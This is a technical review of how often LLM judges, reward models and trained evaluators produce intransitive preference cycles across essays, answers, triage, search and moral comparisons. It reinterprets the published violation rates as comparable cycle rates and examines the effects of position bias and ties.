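Brocai and Becker tested some of the newest judges. Their six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared pairs drawn from 200 student essays and pairs drawn from 200 excerpts from school reading material. The judges picked the better essay or the excerpt that students would find easier to understand. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. The strict cycle rate was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts, while tie-based violations affected between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples.

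Some of the zeros are more informative than others, because a triple can form a strict cycle only if all three of its pairs have a winner. Ministral-3-14B, an open model from Mistral, kept its verdict after a swap on 84% of the excerpt pairs. If pairs were independent, about 59% of its triples would have a winner in all three pairs. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, kept its verdict on only 22% of the excerpt pairs. By the same calculation, about 1% of its triples would have a winner in all three pairs, so it had almost no opportunity to produce a cycle.

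The wide range of essay quality probably also helped Brocai and Becker's judges avoid cycles. Human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6, and many pairs were far apart. Zarei and colleagues' judges had a harder task because the summaries they compared were nearly paraphrases of one another. Both studies used fairly small or inexpensive judges, and Brocai and Becker chose theirs partly because larger models came close to the best possible performance on the essays.

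### Long answers to questions

The rates for long answers are several times higher and differ more between judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between multi-sentence answers to "how" and "why" questions. It reports that, on a sample of these questions, GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's in 15.3%.

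These percentages are not cycle rates in the usual sense, because Jahan and colleagues exclude some triples as "not testable". In their example, a judge prefers B to both A and C. They exclude this triple because neither result of comparing A with C could create a cycle. That is correct, but it means that every triple excluded this way is transitive. Leaving these triples out of the denominator raises the violation rate without any change in the judge's behaviour.

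The size of the effect depends on which outcomes the researchers excluded. If they excluded only the two in which B beats both other answers, six of the eight possible outcomes remain. Two of those six are cycles, so a judge that flipped a coin would have a violation rate of 2/6, or 33%. The comparison between A and C is also irrelevant when B loses to both. If the researchers excluded those two outcomes as well, only four remain and the coin-flip rate rises to 50%.

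The published figures can be converted to approximate cycle rates under either rule, assuming that they are shares of testable triples and that the choice of which answer to call B was arbitrary. B is then equally likely to be the best, middle or worst answer in a transitive triple. If p is the published rate, the cycle rate is 2p/(3 − p) under the narrower rule and p/(3 − 2p) under the wider one.

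| Judge | Published violation rate | Cycle rate if only "B beats both" was excluded | Cycle rate if "B loses to both" was excluded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.3% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o's converted rate is within the range that Gupta and Kumar found for summaries. The other two rates are above that range under both versions of the rule.

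Position bias may explain part of the difference. Jahan and colleagues list the three comparisons as A–B, B–C and C–A. If the judges saw the answers in that order, a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle every time. In a separate test on the same dataset, swapping the answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The judges rank in the same order on this test as on violations, which is consistent with position bias, but three judges are too few to establish the link.

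The three judges were about equally accurate, even though Gemini violated transitivity three times as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 69% of the time, and the other two did so 68% of the time.

Jahan and colleagues report no violation rate for human annotators, and much of their human data could not be used to calculate one. Their largest source is posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if readers' votes gave it a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle because each comment has a single score.

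### Chat answers

UltraFeedback is a set of prompts with answers from several chatbots. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare these answers, varying the order to reduce position bias. They recorded a violation when a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C.

| Judge | Overall quality | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
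| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

Both judges had about a fifth fewer violations when asked about instruction following than when asked which answer was better overall. This fits a warning about human annotators in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020). If the criterion is as broad as "overall quality", an annotator may compare one pair on grammar and the next on style. Amidei argues that a cycle caused by such a change of criterion should not count as inconsistency on the annotator's part.

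The percentages in the table refer to "samples", which could mean triples or prompts. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and Tripathi and colleagues use all four in a related experiment. If a judge compares every pair of four answers without ties and the results contain a cycle, one or two of the four possible triples are cyclic. So if each sample is a prompt, 10.8% of samples means that between 2.7% and 5.4% of triples are cyclic. If each sample is a triple, the rate could be as high as 10.8%.

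The definition can also count ties as violations, since a judge that calls A and C equal does not prefer A to C. Ties may have added few violations, because when Tripathi and colleagues offered other judges a tie option on answers of matched quality, the judges used it for only 2% to 7% of pairs. The researchers name HelpSteer2, another set of chatbot answers, as a second dataset for the transitivity test, but they give figures only for UltraFeedback.

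The lower readings of these figures are close to Xu and colleagues' result on AlpacaEval. They found transitivity violations on 2% to 3% of instructions when they did not count near-even probabilities as ties.

The highest figure for written answers comes from *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where the "cycle inconsistency rate" averaged 44% when judges had to say which reply was more engaging. The study tested eight open models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters, on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, a set of 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and the study recorded the probability it gave to each reply.

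This cannot be a strict cycle rate. Six replies make 20 triples, and at most eight of them can be cyclic, so even the least consistent judge would reach only 40%.

The formula that Qian and colleagues use may explain this. It treats one reply as preferred to another if its probability exceeds 50% when it comes first. If a judge leans toward the first reply, the formula can treat A as preferred to B and B as preferred to A, and so count the same triple as a cycle in each direction. A judge that always picked the first reply would score 200%, and one that always picked the second would score zero. Qian and colleagues average the two orders before they fit rankings, but the 44% suggests that they did not do so before counting cycles.

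A modest position bias would be enough to produce the published number. Suppose a judge ignores quality and picks at random, choosing the first reply 60% of the time. The formula would then find a cycle in one given direction 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and in either direction about 43% of the time. Qian and colleagues also found higher rates on Topical-Chat than on SummEval, and large differences between judges. Because position bias affects the measure so strongly, neither result shows how often the judges' preferences form real cycles.

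### How consistent are people?

None of the available figures show how often human annotators produce cycles on the same texts, which would be a useful comparison. Amidei proposes using transitivity to check annotators, and illustrates the method with invented data. The method corrects for chance, because random verdicts are transitive less often when annotators may declare ties. Amidei also cites a 2017 study by Hui and Berberich that found people's preferences were transitive under forced choice but not when ties were allowed. Amidei suggests that the different chance levels could explain this result, so it may not mean that forcing a choice makes people more consistent.

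*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures for LLM judges and also applies them to people. Each question has six answers, and the judge sees every pair in both orders and may declare ties. One measure, the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree, was 33% for people on complex tasks. The best LLM judges in the study, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. If the two sets of tasks were similarly hard, people were no more stable than the best LLMs.

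The other measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. For people, this averaged 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question. This number can't be converted to a cycle rate, because it also rises when a person's choice changes with the order of the answers, even if there are no cycles. If a person picks A in one order and B in the other, at least one of the two verdicts must change to fit any ranking.

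The two measures together give a rough idea of where the contradictions came from. Six answers make 15 pairs. If 33% of those pairs were unstable, order effects account for at least five of the 6.5 changes. That leaves about 1.5 changes per question for everything else, and reversing a single stable preference takes two changes. So if people followed the same protocol as the LLMs, most of their measured inconsistency came from judging the same pair differently, and relatively little from stable preferences that no ranking could fit.

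Cycle rates for human judges may be scarce because comparing answers takes so long. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level researchers compare answers to 50 of their questions. Each comparison took an average of 7.3 minutes when the answers came from models of varying ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. At the slower pace, comparing every pair of six answers to one question in both orders would take one person more than five hours.

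Pooling the votes of several people is cheaper, but it cannot show how often one person's preferences are cyclic, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive (Condorcet's paradox). *TASTE* (2026) describes a test for cycles in the majority preferences of five raters, who judged sets of four AI-generated graphic designs. In simulation, 21% of sets would contain a cycle if the raters had no real preferences.

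### The rates on a common scale

The last column below converts each published figure to a cycle rate where the data allow it.

| Study | Texts | Published figure | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | News summaries | 0.8–4.1% of triples | 0.8–4.1% |
| Zarei and colleagues | News summaries of similar length | 0–1.7% of order-stable triples | 0–0.75%, with order flips preventing cycles in most triples |
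| Brocai and Becker | Student essays and school texts | 0.0% strict cycles; 3.6–29.3% tie-based violations | 0.0%, with order flips treated as ties |
| Jahan and colleagues | Long answers | 4.7–15.3% of testable triples | Roughly 1.6–10.7%, depending on the exclusion rule |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Chat answers | 6.0–10.8% of samples | 1.5–5.4% if a sample is a prompt with four answers and no ties; otherwise at most 10.8% |
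| Qian and colleagues | Replies in a conversation, judged on engagingness | 44% on average | No conversion possible, because order flips appear to count as preferences |
| Feng and colleagues, human judges | Answers to complex questions | 6.5 changes needed per question | No conversion possible, because order flips add to the total |

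## Do the rates differ when models rank patients, search results or moral and political statements?

LLM judges that compare households, emergency patients or moral wrongs produce cycles in about 0.5% to 5% of triples, which is close to the range for news summaries. The rate of strict cycles is far lower for search results, at under 0.1% of triples, but that figure comes from counting a pair as a tie whenever the verdict flipped with the order of presentation. The studies also differ in their judges, the number of items and the range of quality, so differences in study design could explain most of the gaps between fields.

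### Households and emergency patients

Pokharel and colleagues used records of real households and patients. The household data come from St. Louis, where agencies use separate questionnaires for single adults (35 questions), young people (41) and families (54). The judges chose the household more likely to need homeless services again within two years even if it received help now. The patient data come from a Boston hospital and include vital signs, the main complaint and current medication. The judges chose the patient to see first, using a prompt that explained the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that triage nurses use.

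The judges were three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran them on their own hardware because the records are sensitive. In each dataset, every judge first compared all 435 possible pairs among 30 cases, which the researchers chose to match the overall mix of priority levels. It then compared 40% of the pairs in a larger set of 325 to 698 cases. The largest set, with 698 families, required about 97,000 comparisons.

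If O is the number of triples in which the judge compared all three pairs, and T_obs is the number of those that are cyclic, the estimates for an incomplete tournament are

estimated r = T_obs / O

estimated ζ = 1 − (T_obs / O) × f(n)

where f(n) is the factor that links the cycle rate to ζ. Both are unbiased as long as the researchers sample the pairs at random.

Precision depends mostly on the number of items. In simulated tournaments of 30 items with a ζ of 0.86, the average estimate stayed close to the true value even when the researchers sampled only 20% of pairs, but single estimates varied much more. At 20%, about 32 of the 4,060 triples have all three pairs sampled, and these contain little more than one cycle on average. For the 698 families, a 40% sample includes about 3.6 million such triples.

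For sets this large, f(n) is almost 4, so the cycle rate is approximately (1 − ζ)/4. For example, Qwen's ζ of 0.79 for families gives a cycle rate of about 5%. The table shows the rates calculated with the exact factor, with ζ in brackets, averaged over two runs.

| Records | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 4.1% (0.84) | 1.8% (0.93) | 3.1% (0.88) |
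| 561 young people | 3.7% (0.85) | 2.1% (0.92) | 4.0% (0.84) |
| 698 families | 4.6% (0.82) | 3.4% (0.87) | 5.2% (0.79) |
| 500 emergency patients | 4.0% (0.84) | 2.5% (0.90) | 4.5% (0.82) |

The two runs never differed by more than 0.25 percentage points. Families had the highest violation rate for all three judges. Set size probably doesn't explain this, because the rate barely changed with smaller or larger samples of the same records. Families have the longest questionnaire, which gives a judge more factors to weigh differently from one pair to the next. They also have the largest share of households in the middle priority band. Three questionnaires are too few to tell which explanation is right.

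Violation rates for triage fall within the range for housing, even though the triage prompt supplied an established scale. The scale often can't separate two patients. In the sample of 500, nurses had assigned both patients the same level in 42% of pairs, and for those pairs the prompt's fallback criterion was immediate clinical risk.

Some of these cycles may come from the procedure. In the 30-case tournaments, the researchers put each pair in a random order, which turns position bias into cycles. The same would apply to the larger sets if they randomized the order there too. The judges also sometimes named one case in the answer template and argued for the other in their explanation, so a second model read each response and extracted a decision. For households, its prompt asked who had been selected for transitional housing, although the judges had answered a question about vulnerability.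 Any misreading by the second model would add noise to the verdicts.

Ties could have the opposite effect on the rate. The prompts allowed ties, and if the researchers excluded tied pairs, the complete triples would contain fewer close comparisons than the full set.

### Search results

A search engine can find candidate passages by matching keywords and then have an LLM put them in a better order. In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on this reordering. For each of 43 queries from a standard test collection, every model compared all 4,950 pairs of the top 100 passages, with each pair shown in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie.

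Each query has 161,700 triples. The second column below shows the average number of strict cycles per query, and the third shows the share of all triples that are either strict cycles or tie-based violations. The last column shows the estimated cycle rate if a coin toss had settled every tie.

| Model | Strict cycles per query | Violations, ties included | Cycle rate with ties settled by coin toss |
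|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 104.7 (0.06%) | 3.4% | at least 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.7 (0.05%) | 2.8% | at least 0.9% |
| Flan-UL2 | 50.5 (0.03%) | 3.4% | at least 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.3 (0.02%) | 4.7% | at least 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 (0.02%) | 3.8% | at least 1.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.7 (0.01%) | 6.0% | at least 1.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.4 (0.01%) | 5.5% | at least 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.0 (0.01%) | 2.9% | at least 0.8% |
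| Gemma-7B | 0.7 (under 0.001%) | 8.3% | at least 2.1% |

The coin-toss estimates come from the two kinds of tie-based violation that Zeng and colleagues count. If a coin toss settles each tie, a triple with two ties and one win becomes a cycle a quarter of the time. A triple in which A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C becomes a cycle half the time. The estimates are minimums because they leave out triples with three ties, which are consistent and so aren't counted as violations, but would also become cycles a quarter of the time.

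The strict count can be misleading here. Gemma-7B had the fewest cycles, but its answers favored one position so heavily that most of its pairs were probably ties. It also produced the worst rankings. When the researchers sorted passages from random starting orders with the heapsort algorithm, Gemma's top ten results scored 45 out of 100 for agreement with human relevance ratings. GPT-4 had the best score, 73, despite having the second most cycles. It likely had so many cycles because more of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap, which left more triples in which a cycle was possible.

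Most of the violations are also the kind that a judge would produce if it scored consistently but had trouble telling similar passages apart. Depending on the model, 82% to 99% of them have two ties and one win. Zeng and colleagues point out that some of these ties are between passages that human raters consider unequal, so the models were missing real differences.

Violations matter in search because systems use sorting algorithms that assume transitivity, since comparing every pair is slow. Heapsort needed about 970 comparisons per query, and bubblesort, which repeatedly compares neighbours, needed about 3,570. With GPT-4, bubblesort scored 72 when it started from the keyword ranking and 40 when it started from the reverse of the model's own ranking. The same change lowered heapsort's score by less than one point.

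Ties are a more plausible cause of this than intransitive verdicts, the explanation Zeng and colleagues give. Strict cycles are too rare to be the main cause, and bubblesort does not move a relevant passage past a neighbour it ties with. Their remedy for order flips is consistent with ties being the cause. They turned most ties into wins by comparing the model's probabilities across the two orders, and they added a worked example to the prompt. With random starting orders, bubblesort's score for Llama-3-8B then rose from 54 to 70.

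### Survey answers about politics and the economy

JEV, which had a cycle rate of 0.8%, is a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. It takes a passage and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. TypeSafe hasn't published the architecture, so it is unclear how closely JEV resembles an LLM. However, JEV is a pairwise comparator that can produce cycles, because it receives both texts in the same request and nothing forces it to give each text one fixed score.

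The texts in *JEV versus LLMs* are short answers from American survey respondents. In one survey, respondents explained how interest rates go up or down, and JEV chose the more knowledgeable explanation. In the other, they described what would happen if the government did not raise the debt ceiling, and JEV chose the answer that expressed more uncertainty. Because the comparisons were about knowledge and uncertainty, they do not show whether a model has consistent political preferences.

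The 0.8% comes from the complete tournament of 80 answers. The researchers also report a second measure, based on a larger set of answers, each compared with about twenty others. By that measure, JEV was transitive 98.2% of the time, and six LLMs from an earlier study of the same surveys ranged from 96.0% to 99.1%.

These percentages are probably not shares of triples. If they measure how often A fails to beat C when A beats B and B beats C, then each cycle counts as three failures and each transitive triple as one pass. A failure rate of v would then correspond to a cycle rate of v/(3 − 2v). That gives about 0.6% for JEV, close to the 0.8% from the complete tournament, and 0.3% to 1.4% for the six LLMs.

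JEV falls in the middle of that range, so its low rate probably comes more from the texts than from its unusual design. Respondents' explanations of interest rates range from irrelevant to expert, so many of the pairs are easy to judge. Swapping the order of the two texts changed JEV's verdict on only 8.8% of pairs, compared with the 24% to 53% that Zarei and colleagues found for LLM judges comparing similar summaries.

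### Moral wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* describes a test that asked five models which of two acts was worse. The researchers built six sets of short descriptions of bad behaviour, ordered by how wrong human raters had judged the behaviour. Each set has seven descriptions, one for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly and ran every model without reasoning.

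The researchers analysed the two presentation orders separately, which gave 60 tournaments of 21 verdicts each. In 36 of them, the verdicts fitted a single ranking. Random verdicts would do so 0.24% of the time. The violating triples listed for the other 24 tournaments total 39, or 1.9% of the 2,100 triples across all 60.

| Model | Tournaments without a cycle (of 12) | Cyclic triads (of 420) | Cycle rate |
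|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 9 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 14 | 3.3% |

The number of cycles does not rise or fall steadily with severity. From the most to the least severe set, the counts are 4, 9, 6, 3, 6 and 11, each out of 350 triples. The least severe set has the most cycles, but five of its eleven come from a single Llama tournament.

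The particular items being compared seem to matter more. In the second most serious set, a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. These three acts formed a cycle in five of the ten tournaments for that set. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each produced it in both presentation orders, and GPT-5.2 produced no other cycles in the study. Cycles that arose by chance would be unlikely to involve the same three acts so often.

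The presentation order had little effect on the total number of cycles, with 21 in one order and 18 in the other, but it had a large effect on the rankings. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of violations. In the fifth set, Llama 4 ranked the seven acts without a cycle in each order, but the two rankings disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs. If the researchers had shown each pair once, in a random order, the verdicts would have been close to coin flips and the expected cycle rate close to 25%.

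Averaging the probabilities over all sets and both orders changed the rates again. Four models then had no cycles, while Llama 4 had cycles in 11 of 35 triples (31%), more than a coin-flipping judge would average. Its position effects probably cancelled out, so that small remaining differences decided many of the pairs. The researchers warn that such averages can describe a moral ranking that a model doesn't follow in any individual set.

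### One procedure for facts, jokes and dilemmas

A fair comparison between fields needs the same models and procedure in each. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) comes closest to this. Seven open models compared 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, 50 jokes by funniness, and 50 people by which of them a runaway car should hit. The models judged each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

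Chawla and colleagues test strong stochastic transitivity, which a judge can violate without producing a cycle. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large to be explained by noise around a single ranking. When they held the prompt wording and presentation order fixed, the violations were significant in every combination. Such violations therefore occur on questions with a factual answer as well as on questions of taste or morality.

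The researchers then estimated how many separate rankings each model seemed to be mixing. Subjective questions did not consistently require more rankings than factual ones, as they should if subjectivity were the source of the violations. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B was one ranking for the car dilemmas and for both factual tasks, and about three for jokes. For OLMo 3 7B, it was one for half-lives and nearly five for city populations, although tests on artificial data showed that the method becomes less accurate at five.

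### Which differences between fields hold up

The table sets the cycle rates next to the news summaries from Gupta and Kumar's study.

| Items | Items per set | Cycle rate | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325–698 | 1.8–5.2% | Only small judges, of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Emergency patients | 500 | 2.5–4.5% | Same small judges |
| Search results | 100 | 0.0004–0.06% | Order flips count as ties |
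| Survey answers | 80 | 0.8% | One unusual model, and answers of very uneven quality |
| Moral wrongs | 7 | 0.5–3.3% | Each presentation order forms its own tournament |
| News summaries | 8 | 0.8–4.1% | Three calls per pair, with a majority verdict |

The best-supported differences are between results from the same study. The same three judges, answering the same question, produced more cycles when comparing families than when comparing single adults. On the moral sets, GPT-5.2 had a much lower rate of cycles than Llama 4, but the exact ratio is uncertain because GPT-5.2 had only 2 cycles and Llama 4 had 14.

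The evidence doesn't support ranking the fields by violation rate. The 12 rates for households and patients average 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for summaries, but two of the four models that judged summaries were roughly ten times larger. The rate for search results would have been at least ten times higher for every model if coin tosses had settled the ties.

The sets of moral wrongs and news summaries are the closest in size, and their average rates are similar, at 1.9% and 2.3%. The shares of sets with at least one cycle are also similar, at 40% for the moral sets and 33% to 67% for the articles. The judges and procedures differ, which could hide a modest effect of the subject, but there is no sign that moral questions produce many more cycles than questions about summary quality.

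## How often do trained evaluators and pairwise reward models produce cycles?

Nearly all the rates so far come from general LLMs prompted to compare things, and far less is known about models trained to compare. Nobody appears to have published a strict cycle rate for PairRM, the ranker from *LLM-Blender*, or for the newer reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The closest figures are for duoT5, which ranks search results, and for a group of evaluators that Yu and colleagues trained, but both sets of figures mix cycles with order flips.

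### Models that read two answers and output a preference

PairRM can produce cycles because an answer's score can change with its opponent. Its preference can also flip when the two answers swap positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that these models read the two answers as one sequence and process earlier and later text differently. Developers shuffle the answers during training to reduce the effect, but the output still depends heavily on the order.

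duoT5 has a similar design. It takes a search query and two documents, and returns the probability that the first document is more relevant. Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers*, had it compare every pair of the top 50 documents for each query, in both orders. On three document collections, between 70% and 80% of the triples they tested were transitive. Independent coin flips would score 50%.

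A failure rate of 20% to 30% would correspond to a cycle rate of about 8% to 13% if every comparison had been consistent when the documents were swapped, but Gienapp and colleagues report that only a third to a half were. That figure is uncertain, because some queries scored as high as 73% although the printed formula can't give more than 50%. The formula counts each pair in both orders, and only one of the two can qualify.

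Position bias can also make duoT5 look more transitive than it is. The measure treats "i shown before j" and "j shown before i" as separate verdicts, so a ranker that always picked the first document would score 100%. One that ignored the documents and picked the first 80% of the time would score 76%, which is within duoT5's range of 70% to 80%. duoT5 clearly doesn't ignore the documents, since combining all its verdicts improved the search results. Still, its scores are little guide to how often its preferences form real cycles.

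The inconsistency affected ranking quality. On the collection that duoT5 was trained on, the initial ranking scored 50 out of 100 for agreement with human relevance ratings. Re-ranking with a sorting algorithm that assumes transitivity lowered the score to 42, while methods that combined every comparison scored between 69 and 71.

### Evaluators trained on another model's verdicts

A generative evaluator writes an explanation and then names the better answer. Like an ordinary LLM judge, it can produce cycles because it can weigh different qualities in different pairs. Developers often train such evaluators on a larger model's verdicts, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the smaller model learns the larger one's contradictions.

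They tested this on AlpacaEval, which has questions from five collections and publishes the answers of the chatbots on its leaderboard. They used the answers of 14 chatbots for training and those of seven others for testing. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared each pair of training answers in both orders, which gives 182 verdicts on 91 pairs for a question with 14 answers. For each collection, they then trained two evaluators from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, one on all the verdicts and the other on a filtered set.

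The filter finds groups of answers that have no clear ranking because of cycles or order flips. It re-ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins, treats equal numbers as ties, and keeps only the verdicts that agree with the new ranking. If A, B and C form a cycle and have the same number of wins, the new ranking ties them. The teacher had to name a winner every time, so the filter discards all six verdicts among them. Overall, it kept about 80% of the data.

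The table shows the share of answers in non-transitive components. Qwen2.5-Max scored 68.0% on this measure. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B as the smaller model. Each post-training figure is an average over five evaluators, each tested on all five collections.

| Evaluator | Built on Qwen2.5-7B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| After training on all verdicts | 64.3% | 60.6% |
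| After training on filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 48.1% |

The filtered data gave the lower figure in all 50 combinations of base model, training collection and test collection. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain this. When Yu and colleagues instead removed a random 20% of verdicts and tested each Qwen evaluator on its own collection, the average was 60.1%, compared with 59.9% for the full data and 46.7% for the filtered data.

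The contradictory verdicts in the training data therefore limited how much the evaluators improved. Training on the unfiltered verdicts still made both small models more consistent than before, so "inherited" is a slightly misleading word for the effect.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from fewer cycles. The measure counts order flips as two-way links between answers, and the filter removes order flips along with cycles. If the teacher picks whichever answer comes first, its two verdicts on that pair contradict each other, and the filter always discards at least one because no ranking can agree with both. An evaluator trained on what remains may just have less position bias, which would lower the score even if its strict cycle rate stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have removed only the order flips from the training data, or counted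 strict cycles among pairs with the same winner in both orders.

Filtering also helped much less when the prompt allowed ties. Tested on their own collections, the Qwen evaluators averaged 78.5% after training on all verdicts and 75.1% after training on filtered ones. On one of the five collections, filtering made the figure worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to their rule of leaving out components in which every pair is a tie, since the evaluator trained on unfiltered data declared more ties on that collection.

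The filter greatly reduced the measured contradictions, but in the main experiment the evaluators' agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Yu and colleagues also tested Auto-J-13B, an evaluator that other developers had trained and released. It scored 56.6%, below Qwen2.5-Max and the evaluators trained on unfiltered verdicts. They left out PandaLM and JudgeLM, two other well-known evaluators, because the test required reading more than the 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) that each can handle at a time. No other study appears to have published a cycle rate for either.

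### Reward models in knockout tournaments

Some generative reward models choose among several answers by a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison advances to the next round. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses this method with trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to pick one of eight answers to a math problem. The accuracy of the surviving answers rises with each round.

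A knockout with eight answers takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28, but a knockout can't reveal cycles. Finding a cyclic triad among answers A, B and C requires comparing all three pairs, and in a knockout the first of the three to lose is eliminated before it can meet both of the others. The results of a knockout are therefore always compatible with a single ranking, even if the model would produce many cycles when comparing every pair.

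Cycles can still affect which answer wins. Suppose the last three answers are A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A is matched with B first, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever answer is left out of the first match wins, so the result depends on the draw. Rising accuracy shows that the model usually prefers correct answers to incorrect ones, but cycles can occur among answers that are all correct or all incorrect.

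*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament judged by prompted LLMs. Several verifiers each compare two solutions on a different aspect, and the majority decides which one advances. This is the same majority rule as in the blue-sky example, so it can produce cycles. According to the paper, a strong solution may be eliminated early in a difficult match, but this is rarely a problem in practice.

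Other systems need fewer comparisons because they use reference answers, which also affects what a transitivity test can detect. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), a judge compares sampled answers with reference answers that a model wrote with a hint. The paper tests transitivity on triples with a reference answer in the middle. The judge compares each of the other two answers with that reference, but the result between those two comes from their scores against the whole set of references. If there were only one reference, an answer that beat it would always outscore an answer that lost to it, so a strict cycle would be impossible. A low violation rate in this test therefore partly reflects the scoring method and may not mean that the judge is consistent.

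### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model (GPM) is the model from Zhang and colleagues that represents each answer as a list of numbers. The clock-face version uses two numbers per answer. If A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂, the preference for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

A positive result means A wins. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign, so the GPM can't produce order flips. It can produce cycles, but doesn't always. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, the difference of scores in the Bradley–Terry model. On the clock face, a cycle is possible only if the arrows spread over more than half the circle.

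To test whether the model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, which rates each answer on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on truthfulness. They labelled each pair by its chosen criterion, which gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. They trained models on each dataset for 50 passes through the data, then tested them on different pairs from the same dataset.

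The GPM was right 100% of the time on all four datasets, while scalar reward models were right between 50.0% and 62.9% of the time. No ranking of three answers that form a cycle can agree with more than two of the three preferences, so a scalar model can score at most 67% on such data if all three pairs count equally. Zhang and colleagues compare the scalar models' scores with random guessing, but three of the four models scored about 62%, which is close to that limit.

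The 100% measures how well the GPM can fit cycles, not how often it produces them in ordinary use, because the researchers selected only cyclic triples for the test. To measure frequency, they would need to train the model on ordinary preferences, have it compare every pair in sets of answers that weren't selected for cycles, and count the cyclic triads. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a count. For comparison, the prompted judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback violated transitivity on 6.0% to 10.8% of samples.

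Whether a GPM can fit cycles also depends on how many numbers it uses per answer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth answer that beats the other three, which still form a cycle, and a GPM with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle. On the clock face, an arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle clockwise from it, so the fourth answer could beat the other three only if they all lay within half the circle, where three arrows can't form a cycle. Longer lists of numbers remove this limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough list can represent any pattern of preferences among a given set of answers.

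### Benchmarks made of isolated pairs

Developers usually evaluate reward models by accuracy on pairs with a known better answer. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark of this kind, Zhang and colleagues report 91.9% for their best GPM built on Llama-3.1-8B, and 90.6% for a scalar reward model built on the same LLM. The difference doesn't show that the GPM benefits from being able to represent cycles, because isolated pairs never share enough answers to form a cycle, so a scalar model could also score 100%.

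*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated images, also warns that accuracy doesn't fully describe a comparator's reliability, and that a model trained with pairwise verdicts may receive contradictory feedback on the same pair of images.

Even with several answers per question, a benchmark can miss cycles if it compares only some of the pairs. RewardBench 2 has sets of one good answer and three worse ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, calculate accuracy on these sets by comparing the good answer with each of the worse ones. These three comparisons can't form a cycle, because none of them is between two of the worse answers.

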